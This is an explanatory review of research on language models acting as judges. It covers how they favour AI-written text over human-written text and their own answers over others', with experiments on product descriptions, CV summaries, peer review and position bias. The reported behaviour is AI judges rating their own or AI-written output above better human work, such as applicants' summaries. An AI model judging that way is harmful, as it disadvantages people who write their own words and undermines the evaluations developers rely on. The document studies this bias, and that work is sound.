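# Do language models favour AI-written text and their own answers, and why?

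## How language models judge text, and what their preferences could mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. These models can both write and assess text. A company can ask one to choose the better of two answers to a customer, mark an essay, or recommend one of two products from their descriptions. A model that compares, scores or checks text in this way is called a judge.

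In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that, in most cases, models chose products, scientific papers and films with AI-written descriptions more often than people did. Other experiments have found that models acting as judges rate their own answers above those of other models, a tendency called self-preference. Researchers disagree about what causes these two patterns. The AI-written text may be better, or easier for a model to predict. A more far-reaching possibility is that models count other AI systems as their own kind and humans as outsiders.

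Developers use judges' verdicts to rank models and to train new ones. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that a model trained on its own verdicts may learn to satisfy its own preferences without getting better at the task. Laurito and colleagues warn that if AI assistants screen offers of work or goods and favour AI-written ones, people must pay for AI writing help or lose out. The paper calls this cost a "gate tax".

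### How a judge gives a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued that models are useful as judges because they can work at large scale and explain their verdicts. It also named several weaknesses. Judges favoured answers in certain positions, and favoured long answers even when shorter ones were clearer or more accurate. They also seemed to favour their own answers, which the paper called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology.

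Pombal and colleagues distinguish three judging formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two texts. In direct assessment, it scores a single text on a fixed scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it checks a single text against one or more requirements and answers yes or no to each. For example, one test of instruction-following requires that the answer contain no commas. A short program can check this, so researchers can count exactly how often a judge wrongly passes its own answer. Most real tasks can't be checked this way, so researchers compare the judge with human raters or a panel of other models.

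Bias appears as too many wins for the favoured author in a pairwise test, and as leniency in scores and rubrics. Some judges are lenient towards everybody, so self-preference in these formats is the extra leniency a judge shows its own answers.

A pairwise verdict is usually a single letter, but a model computes a probability for every possible next word before it produces one, and those probabilities carry more information than the letter does. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, labelled two answers A and B and asked the judge for an explanation followed by a letter. They then read off the probabilities of the two letters at the point where the verdict came. The score for answer A is

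score(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The division removes whatever probability the model gave to other outputs, such as a tie. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2 and everything else 0.2, the score for A is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the judge favours neither. Laurito and colleagues counted choices instead. Their judges answered in free text, a second query extracted the choice, and the result was the share of valid choices that went to the AI-written text.

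### Position bias and order swapping

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. Its strength depends on the model and the material. In the tests by Laurito and colleagues, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the first item in 73% of film comparisons, 57% of product comparisons and 47% of paper comparisons.

Some newer models have the same problem. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of text summaries where swapping the order of the two texts changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had 908 such comparisons. It chose whichever text came second both before and after the swap in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker lean. The direction of the bias can change even for a single model, so researchers cannot measure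 it once and subtract it everywhere. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, leaned towards the second text in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the first answer won most of its votes on 21 of 29 questions.

The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order of the two texts the second time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses the term "position flip" for cases where the judge then prefers the other text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers and found that the second verdict did not match the first in 25% of cases for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for the small model Qwen3-4B and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B.

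Researchers treat these conflicts in different ways. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes a common rule that counts two conflicting verdicts as a tie. Pombal and colleagues use the same rule, but if one run produces a winner and the other a tie, they keep the winner. Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores, so an answer that scores 0.75 when shown first and 0.35 when shown second gets 0.55.

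Swapping gives both texts the same chance, but it does not recover the full strength of a judge's preference. Laurito and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary judge. It picks the first item 80% of the time, whatever the content, and in the remaining 20% of cases it picks the AI-written text nine times out of ten. Each text comes first equally often, so the automatic picks give the AI-written text 40 percentage points, half of 80. The other picks add 18 points, which is 90% of 20. The measured rate is 58%, although the judge favours AI-written text 90% of the time whenever content decides. In general, if f is the share of picks that depend on place alone and p is the preference in all other picks, then

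measured rate = f/2 + (1 − f) × p

A large f pulls every result towards 50%, so a strong preference may look modest when measured. The share f is smaller than the overall share of first picks, because choices based on content also favour the first item half the time. If GPT-4's picks in the film test followed this simple pattern, 73% of them being first picks would put f at about 47%.

Position can affect a judge's score even when it sees only one text at a time. Choosing from a rubric that lists several score levels is a multiple-choice question, and the judge can favour a score because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found significant position bias of this kind across six judges and four datasets. Its method shuffles the list so that each score appears equally often in each place.

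### Perplexity

One explanation of judges' preferences depends on how predictable a text is to the judge. The usual measure is perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it for a text W of N words as

perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence, which is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. Longer texts have smaller probabilities because the product has more factors, and taking the Nth root corrects for that. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and N is the number of tokens.

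If a model gives each word in a four-word text a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The inverse is 16, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so the perplexity is 2. If each word has a probability of 0.1, the text has a probability of 0.0001, the inverse is 10,000, and the perplexity is 10. At each word, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2 equally likely words in the first case and among 10 in the second. Low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the model.

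A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a five-word text, "red red red red blue". Its perplexity is 3 for a model that assigns equal probability to red, green and blue, and 1.89 for a model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each.

This matters for judges because a model writes by drawing words according to the probabilities it assigns them, so likely words come up most. Its own text therefore tends to have low perplexity for it, as Wataoka and colleagues confirmed for the models they tested. Predictable text isn't necessarily good, though, since clichés are easy to predict and a correct answer can be hard to predict if its wording is unusual.

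### Three preferences that experiments can confuse

AI-AI bias is a language model's preference for AI-written over human-written text beyond what the quality of the text explains. Testing for it requires comparing AI-written with human-written text and checking their quality independently. For the quality check, Laurito and colleagues used the choices of a small group of people who did not know who had written each text.

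Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other authors. Tests of it often use only answers written by models, so they don't measure how the judge would treat a human author.

Family preference is a model's tendency to favour the outputs of models from its own developer or line, such as the larger and smaller versions of Google's Gemma 3. Family boundaries are not sharp. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on other models' outputs, and that nobody has settled how to measure how closely they are related.

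A single result can mix these preferences. When GPT-4 picks its own product description over one a person wrote, it could be favouring AI-written text, its own text, or both. Replacing GPT-4's description with one from an unrelated model removes this ambiguity. The preferences can also conflict. A judge that ranks its own answer above a better one from another company's model favours one AI over another, which loyalty to AI systems in general would not explain.

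### In-group identification

Social psychologists call a group that a person belongs to an in-group, and other groups out-groups. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, define in-group bias as the tendency to favour the in-group over the out-group in evaluations and behaviour. According to their social identity theory, people's self-image comes partly from the groups they see themselves as belonging to, and because they want that image to be good, they look for comparisons that favour their own group.

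The theory grew out of the minimal-group experiments, which Henri Tajfel described in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970). *Minimal Group Effect*, a page from the open-science teaching project FORRT, describes the 1971 version. Tajfel's team asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess the number of dots on a screen or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then told each participant privately which group they were in. They said the groups were based on these answers, but had assigned them at random. Participants then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups.

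Participants favoured their own group, although the groups had no history of conflict and participants could not pay themselves. According to Tajfel and Turner, they cared more about getting more than the other group than about getting the largest possible payment for their own. In 1973, Billig and Tajfel found the same favouritism when they told participants that the groups were assigned at random. Similarity could not explain this result, because members shared only a group name.

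That last step has no counterpart in an ordinary comparison of AI-written and human-written text, because the two differ in style as well as origin, and a judge may respond to the style alone. In-group identification means counting oneself a member of a group and favouring other members because they are members, not just because their text is similar. Tajfel and Turner add that members must identify with the group themselves, and it is not enough for outsiders to define them as one. People class all language models together as "AI", but that doesn't show how the models treat one another. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original design by giving AI agents a minimal-group task.

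The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) reports that, even in people, researchers no longer expect strong identification with a group to lead directly to bias in its favour. Competitive settings can strengthen the bias, and cooperative settings can weaken it.

### Six candidate explanations

The favoured text may simply be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge that writes good answers should score them highly, so a raw gap between its scores for its own answers and for others' can reflect quality as well as bias. The paper compares each score with a separate "gold" judgment of the answer's quality.

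A judge may also make mistakes that only look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that the judge gets wrong. A judge that cannot solve a problem may fail to see that its own answer is wrong, and it might vote for the same wrong answer from anyone else. A test that counts only the judge's votes for itself would misclassify these mistakes as favouritism.

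Shared training could lead a judge to favour related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies judges that assess models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model. Such models can pick up the traits that the judge rewards. Wataoka and colleagues propose instead that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng propose in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. To test this, they used extra training to change how well models recognised their own text, and checked whether self-preference also changed.

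Group identification depends on what the judge takes the author to be, so researchers test it by naming an author. In a blind condition, the judge receives only the text. In a labelled condition, it also receives a statement, true or false, of who wrote it. The label effect is the change in judgement caused by this statement alone.

| Explanation | Why the judge favours a text | What the preference should do |
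|---|---|---|
| Better text | The text is better | Vanish between texts of equal quality; appear in careful human raters too |
| Judging error | The judge cannot tell which answer is right | Cluster on questions the judge gets wrong; be as strong for another model's wrong answers |
| Shared training | Judge and author learned from similar text, or one from the other | Grow with the closeness of their training; fade for unrelated models |
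| Familiarity | The text is predictable to the judge | Follow perplexity, whoever the author is |
| Self-recognition | The judge identifies the text as its own | Rise with the ability to identify its own text; not extend to other models |
| Group identification | The judge counts itself and the author as fellow AIs | Follow the label "AI", even on human text; extend to AIs unlike the judge |

Several of these causes can operate together. Models with similar training are likely to find each other's text predictable, so shared training, familiarity or both could explain a preference for text from related models. A model's own text may be both the most predictable to it and the easiest for it to recognise. To separate these causes, an experiment must change one and hold the others fixed. One good way is to label a human-written text "AI", which changes the stated source but not the wording.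 If the judge then rates the text higher, it may be favouring AI as a group, or it may be treating the label as evidence of accuracy because it has learned that AI systems tend to be accurate on the subject.

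## Choosing AI-written text over human-written text

Economists often test for hiring discrimination by sending out job applications that differ only in a sign of who the applicant is. In a 2007 study, Swedish employers received identical letters, some under Swedish-sounding names and some under Arab-sounding ones. Laurito and colleagues based their experiment on that study but used writing style in place of the name. Their judges saw two unlabelled descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and had to choose which to recommend.

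### The three experiments

The human texts were 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from the project's public data and found that the published runs cover only 93 of the papers.

Five models each wrote a rival description of every item: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Each model then judged its own texts and those of the other four.

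The writing models had to describe each item without seeing the human-written version. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a plain list of features, and the writing model received that list and the product's title. For papers, the writing model received the full text without the abstract, along with a length limit, because AI abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it received only the title and year and had to rely on what it had learned in training. The film test therefore controls content less tightly, since the two summaries may mention different parts of the plot.

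The selection prompts imitated ordinary requests to an assistant. In the product prompt, according to the 2024 draft by Laurito and colleagues, a client wanted a decision, and the judge had to pick one product even if the two were nearly identical. The paper prompt asked which of two papers would better suit a literature review with room for only one. In the film test, the judge had to recommend one film for purchase. None of these prompts asked which text was better written. A judge that keeps recommending the AI-described item is either treating the style as evidence about the item or favouring the style itself.

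Every judge saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI-described item. People judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Writer | People | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
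| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The product result is the strongest and holds for all five judges, which chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The film results are the weakest and least stable. When judging films, GPT-3.5 failed to give a clear choice in 108 to 142 of the 500 comparisons for each writer. Żatuchin found three runs in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, and GPT-4's share of the choices was 54%, 66% and 70%. The published figure comes from the run with 70%.

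### Why only the gap counts as bias

A judge might have good reason to choose the AI-described product 89% of the time if the description gave useful signs of quality. Laurito and colleagues used human choices to check for this. They assumed that any valid sign of quality in the prose should also influence a careful human reader, so the human rate sets an upper limit on how much of the models' preference is justified. They counted only the excess as AI-AI bias, which also excludes what they call "AI charisma", a general appeal of AI prose that works on people too. For GPT-4's abstracts, the human rate is 61%, and the 17 points above it are the bias.

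The human rates come from 13 research assistants recruited through an online job board, six for each type of item. The authors call this test preliminary. The assistants could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. The 2024 draft counted those answers in the total, which lowered the human rates by several points. If the published figures count them too, the gaps are somewhat too large. That could matter for papers and films, but the effect is too small to explain the 53-point gap.

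The assumption behind the upper limit could also be wrong. The 2024 draft allows that models may be "superhuman" shoppers that notice real signs of quality people miss. This is hard to defend for the product test, because both texts describe the same product and neither choice is better. The judges may still be following a rule that works in real markets, such as that careful descriptions come from reliable sellers. But online shoppers would have reason to learn the same rule, and the human raters leaned towards the human-written text.

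In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal, Yu (2025) objected that human descriptions may simply be less polished. Yu also argued that the judges may respond to regularities of style without detecting an AI author, since nothing in the test identifies one. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that online sellers often hire professional writers and that scientists put great effort into abstracts. They largely accepted the point about style. The result could be a halo effect, in which a judge that favours the prose also favours the thing it describes. They still consider this a defect, because a description's style is poor evidence that the product is good.

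Yu also suggested that models trained to communicate effectively may prefer effective text. The reply was that effectiveness depends on the audience. A description that persuades models but not people is effective only for models, and the experiment set out to measure this risk.

Laurito and colleagues also suggest that a judge might be marking down certain human writers without favouring AI text itself. Human prose can carry signs of the writer's class, ethnicity, gender or nationality, which AI prose mostly lacks, and language models have known biases against some of these groups. The researchers think the preference probably combines this effect with a response to AI style, but their data cannot separate the two. If this explanation is right, the gap should be large for human texts with such signs and small for texts without them. The ranking of the three tests fits loosely, since individual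 sellers' product descriptions may reveal more about their authors than edited encyclopedia entries do. It would fit equally well if the product descriptions were just the worst-written human texts of the three.

### Do people prefer AI writing too?

If AI-written text is better, careful human readers should also choose it when they don't know who wrote it. Laurito and colleagues' raters chose the AI-written text for films and for GPT-4's abstracts, but the human-written text for products. Most larger tests with human readers use fiction.

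Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 people rate short stories written by people and by ChatGPT. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2026), in *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes*, reports that readers liked the AI stories more, particularly when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. Every reader was told who had written the story, sometimes falsely, so the test was not strictly blind. Weisberg suggested that AI prose is clearer and easier to process, and noted that the AI stories usually stated their themes outright.

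In a much smaller, fully blind test, Farrell (2026), *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories received higher average ratings and more readers preferred them, but the differences were modest, and a single story can't represent human fiction or even Moravia's work.

Whether readers prefer human or AI text depends partly on their expertise. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared human and AI excerpts using 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. When the AI excerpts came from ordinary prompts, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts by a factor of six for faithfulness to a given style and eight for writing quality. General readers had no clear preference on style but favoured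 the AI on quality, choosing its excerpts in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 on quality, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

These results weaken the human comparison in the product, paper and film tests, because the size of the measured bias depends on whether the six raters happened to share the tastes of writing graduates or of the general public. The results also partly support the "better text" explanation. Many people like AI prose when they don't know its source, so ordinary readers share some of the models' preference for AI abstracts and film summaries. But popularity with general readers is a weak measure of quality if the readers with the most training disagree. The explanation also doesn't account for the product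 result, where people preferred the human descriptions.

Models do not favour AI-written text in every test. In one literary test, reported in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), they chose unlabelled AI passages 49.4% of the time.

### A taste that the models share

The judges in the product, paper and film tests sometimes judged their own texts, so part of their preference could be self-preference. Żatuchin tested this by arranging the results in tables of five writers by five judges and fitting the equation

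share(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + error

share(i, j) is how often judge j chose writer i's text over the human one, and μ is the overall average. aᵢ measures how attractive writer i's text is to all the judges, and bⱼ measures how strongly judge j favours AI text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text.

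With a full table, γ is the average of the five cells where models judge their own text minus the average of the other twenty. For products, these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a difference of 1.3 points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 points for films. Across all three tests, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

To see whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 arrangements gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so the result is well within what chance allows. In simulations, the test found a true preference of 5 points 97% of the time, but it could easily miss one of 3 points or less. Even so, any preference the judges had for their own writing was far smaller than the gap between judges and people on GPT-4's product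 descriptions, which the judges chose 41 to 59 points more often.

Position bias could have hidden self-preference, and it nearly did for Llama 3.1 70B. The model chose by list position in 72% of comparisons involving its own product descriptions, against 26% for other writers' descriptions. This lowered its rate of choosing its own text from 83% to 63%, making it appear biased against its own writing. After Żatuchin removed the comparisons decided by order, Llama favoured its own text by about 2 percentage points. Across the four sets of results where the records allow this check, removing those comparisons left the average difference almost unchanged.

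Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest because the business depends partly on whether models have the same preferences. The figures come entirely from public data on models from 2023 and 2024, and don't cover judges that score longer answers.

### Choosing between CV summaries

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025; revised June 2026) tested models' preference for AI-written text in hiring, on a larger scale and with tighter controls. The study used 2,245 CVs from 24 occupations, written by job seekers before AI writing tools became common. The researchers removed the short summary at the top of each CV and had nine models each write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. Each model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

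Xu and colleagues define bias as the rate at which a model chooses its own summary minus the rate at which it chooses the human-written one. The two rates add up to 100%, so a bias of 82% means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human-written one 9%. Without controls for quality, eight of the nine models had a bias of between 26% and 98%.

The researchers controlled for quality in two ways. They used a regression to adjust for features such as length, word choice, tone and similarity to the rest of the CV, and the six largest models still had biases of 67% to 82%. They also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where these people judged the applicant's summary to be better.

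A remaining weakness of this design is that the models wrote their summaries from the whole CV, while applicants had often left their best facts for the sections below. In one example, the applicant wrote about a friendly attitude and a talent for solving problems, while GPT-4o's version mentioned a university degree, a second language and a record of customer satisfaction. A judge that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's. The regression includes measures of overlap with the rest of the CV, but these don't count qualifications.

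To address this, a second version of the experiment had the models revise the applicant's own summary, with instructions to improve the wording without adding or removing information. Based on the regression results, the table gives the estimated share of choices that went to the model's own text in both versions, for summaries equal on the measured features.

| Judge | New summary from the CV | Revision of the applicant's summary |
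|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 47% |

Extra information probably explains part of the original preference, most clearly for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. Yet the large models still chose the revised wording at least 73% of the time. This is better evidence than the original comparison that the models respond to style. But the revisions may also have been clearer in ways the regression didn't measure and so couldn't adjust for. The two smallest models showed little or no preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to stylistic features that resemble their own writing.

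The preference was smaller and less consistent when both summaries came from models. After the quality adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own new summaries over GPT-4o's 56% of the time and over Llama's 58% of the time. GPT-4o chose its own over DeepSeek-V3's only 41% of the time, and Llama chose its own about half the time against both. Using the human ratings to control for quality, Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant self-preference in any pairing. With the revised summaries, GPT-4o preferred both competitors' versions to its own. Like Żatuchin's analysis, this suggests that the large preference over human writing is mostly a preference for AI text in general, with a smaller and less reliable preference for a model's own text.

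Telling the judge to focus on content, and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the CV, lowered the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise their own text. But the instruction to focus on content could lower the bias even if models don't recognise their own text, by making them give less weight to style.

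The team then simulated shortlisting. In each run, they pooled the human and AI versions of summaries from five applicants in one occupation, and the judge that had written the AI versions chose four of the ten. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. Applicants with the judge's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the car trade. Real employers see whole CVs and never receive two versions from the same person, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real labour market.

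### Newer judges and scientific papers

Some later studies have tested other kinds of text and more recent models. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that language models acting as judges preferred generated summaries to human-written ones, even when the generated summaries came from smaller models. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. It appeared both in judges that tended to choose the first summary and in judges that tended to choose the second, so position bias does not explain it.

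Scientific reviewing is a harder case because a reviewer can misjudge a paper's content. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 played every role in a simulated review, including three reviewers and the authors replying to them. Among pairs with the same keywords, the AI paper scored higher in 66% and the human paper in 26%. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as reviewers.

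The average scores were similar, at 6.21 for AI papers and 5.94 for human papers. But papers needed a 6 for acceptance, and so many scores were close to 6 that 78% of the AI papers passed, compared with 49% of the human papers.

Human annotators disagreed with these verdicts. In 15 pairs, they chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. But Li and colleagues had picked the pairs with the largest differences in score, so the disagreement is probably smaller across all 100. The system that wrote the AI papers never ran its experiments and only predicted their results. Predicted results can be neater than real ones, so the AI reviewers may have scored these papers higher for their convincing findings as well as their AI style.

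To isolate the effect of wording, Li and colleagues ran a separate test in which a model rephrased human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. The gain is small, but it comes from wording alone and is enough to get some papers accepted. The reviewers also gave lower scores to human papers whose abstracts contained many negative words, which are common in papers about risks, bias or limitations. They did not mark down AI-written papers with such words, perhaps because those abstracts kept a positive tone.

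The results are different for real peer reviews. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews contained a substantial share of AI text. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than reviewers who didn't. For AI-assisted papers, the difference was 0.63 points. The additional 0.38 points or so for AI-assisted papers looks like favouritism.

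Most of the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues looked only at papers that had received both kinds of review, so that each paper served as its own control. The effect fell to about 0.10 points, just short of statistical significance. When they divided the papers by quality, as measured by a separate human review, they found no significant difference in any group.

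Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. Suppose a reviewer adds one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If half of the AI-assisted papers are weak but only a fifth of the others are, AI-assisted papers will gain 0.5 points on average and the others 0.2. The reviewer will seem to favour AI writing, even though the bonus depends only on whether a paper is weak.

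The researchers found a similar pattern when GPT-4o wrote whole reviews without human help. It rated almost every paper 6 or 7. This favoured AI-assisted papers across a sample of all ICLR submissions, but not among accepted papers.

The evidence against favouritism is incomplete. Each quality group had only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest effect, and a separate regression still showed some extra leniency towards papers of middling quality. The AI-assisted papers were also mostly human work with some AI wording, whereas in the other experiments models wrote the entire AI text. Still, the study shows how differences in quality can look like AI-AI bias when papers and reviewers are not randomly matched. The experiments with paired descriptions avoid this problem because both texts describe the same item.

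The models used as judges in these studies are also no longer current. Those in the product, paper and film tests date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest that Li and colleagues used date from mid-2025. The results establish a preference in several generations of models, but they don't measure its size in current ones.

### The gate tax

Laurito and colleagues argue that the gate tax, the price of AI writing help, harms people whether or not they pay it. People who can't or won't pay lose sales, jobs or publications, while those who pay gain only a way to overcome the judging model's bias. If the bias comes partly from markers of disfavoured social groups, it may be strongest against the people with the least access to good AI tools.

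The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's 66% of the time, so a person may have to buy access to a stronger writing model to get the larger advantage. But the judges largely shared the same preferences, so an applicant may not need to know which model an employer uses. The simulated gain of 23% to 60% in shortlisting applies to applicants who used the judge's own model. The simulation did not test other models, but GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek-V3's summaries suggests that a competitor's tool could sometimes work as well.

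Xu and colleagues also warn that, over repeated rounds of hiring, applicants would copy whichever style succeeds, and the style of the dominant models would become the standard. Once every applicant used AI, it would give nobody an advantage, but each would still have to use it to avoid falling behind.

Yu notes that it is unclear whether to correct the judges or give more people access to AI writing help. Wider access would protect people who can't pay for that help, but only correcting the judges would help a capable writer who wants to submit their own words.

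## Measuring self-preference and removing judging error

A high rate of voting for itself does not show that a judge is biased, because a strong model often deserves to win.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared the win rates that LLM judges gave to six models with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it. For Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, the difference was 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited and the differences were small, the researchers left open whether the models were biased towards their own answers. They noted that a controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

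In the same study, GPT-4 graded two other models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, and to 3 when it had a reference solution. None of the answers were its own, so these were judging errors, which can be mistaken for self-preference when a model grades its own answers.

### Checking votes against right answers

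In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks whose answers a program can check: the maths problems in MATH500, the multiple-choice knowledge questions in MMLU and the short Python tasks in MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models.

Models that did better on a task also chose their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each of the three tasks. They were also better judges. In comparisons where exactly one answer was right, a model's accuracy at the task and its accuracy at picking the right answer had a correlation of between 0.71 and 0.90. When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer in such comparisons, that answer was right at least 95% of the time in maths and 81% to 89% of the time on the other tasks. Chen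 and colleagues conclude that strong models favour their own answers mainly because those answers are better.

Those percentages can overstate how well the models judge, however. A model that had the right answer in 95% of these comparisons could vote for itself every time, without reading anything, and still be right 95% of the time. Unearned self-preference is a harder test because it counts only the comparisons in which the judge's answer is wrong and the other is right. Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), voted for itself in 86% of these cases in maths and 73% on MMLU, compared with 55% and 52% across all comparisons. The stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to vote for their own answer when it was wrong and the other was right.

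Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but their test can't separate that from judging error, because every comparison includes the judge's own answer.

### Checking votes against neutral judges

For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* took its "gold" judgments from three models that had written none of the answers: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It measured bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate these three models give them.

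One comparison from the paper shows why this helps. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to an assistant, neutral judges put Qwen2.5-72B's win rate against Llama 3.1 70B at 54.5%. Qwen put its own win rate at 52.3%, so it underrated its answers by 2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's figure only with Llama's, which was 50.0%, would have made Qwen seem to favour itself.

By this measure, small models were by far the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, and the 14B version by only 2.1. The paper concludes that larger models show less self-preference, which seems to contradict the finding that stronger models stand by their wrong answers more often.

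The neutral judges can also be wrong. The researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. People gave the large model a win rate of 63% and the neutral judges gave it 66%, but the people and the judges agreed on only 74 pairs. A measured bias of two or three points could therefore come from the neutral judges' errors.

### Earned and unearned votes

Roytburg and colleagues split a judge's bias into two parts, which helps to explain the conflict over model size. Let accuracy be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Earned self-preference is how often the judge votes for itself in those comparisons, and unearned self-preference is how often it does so in the rest. Its overall rate of voting for itself is then

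accuracy × earned + (1 − accuracy) × unearned

The bias is this rate minus the accuracy, since an ideal judge would vote for itself exactly as often as it deserved. Rearranging gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned self-preference − accuracy × (1 − earned self-preference)

The first term is the undeserved credit the judge gives itself, and the second is the deserved credit it fails to give itself.

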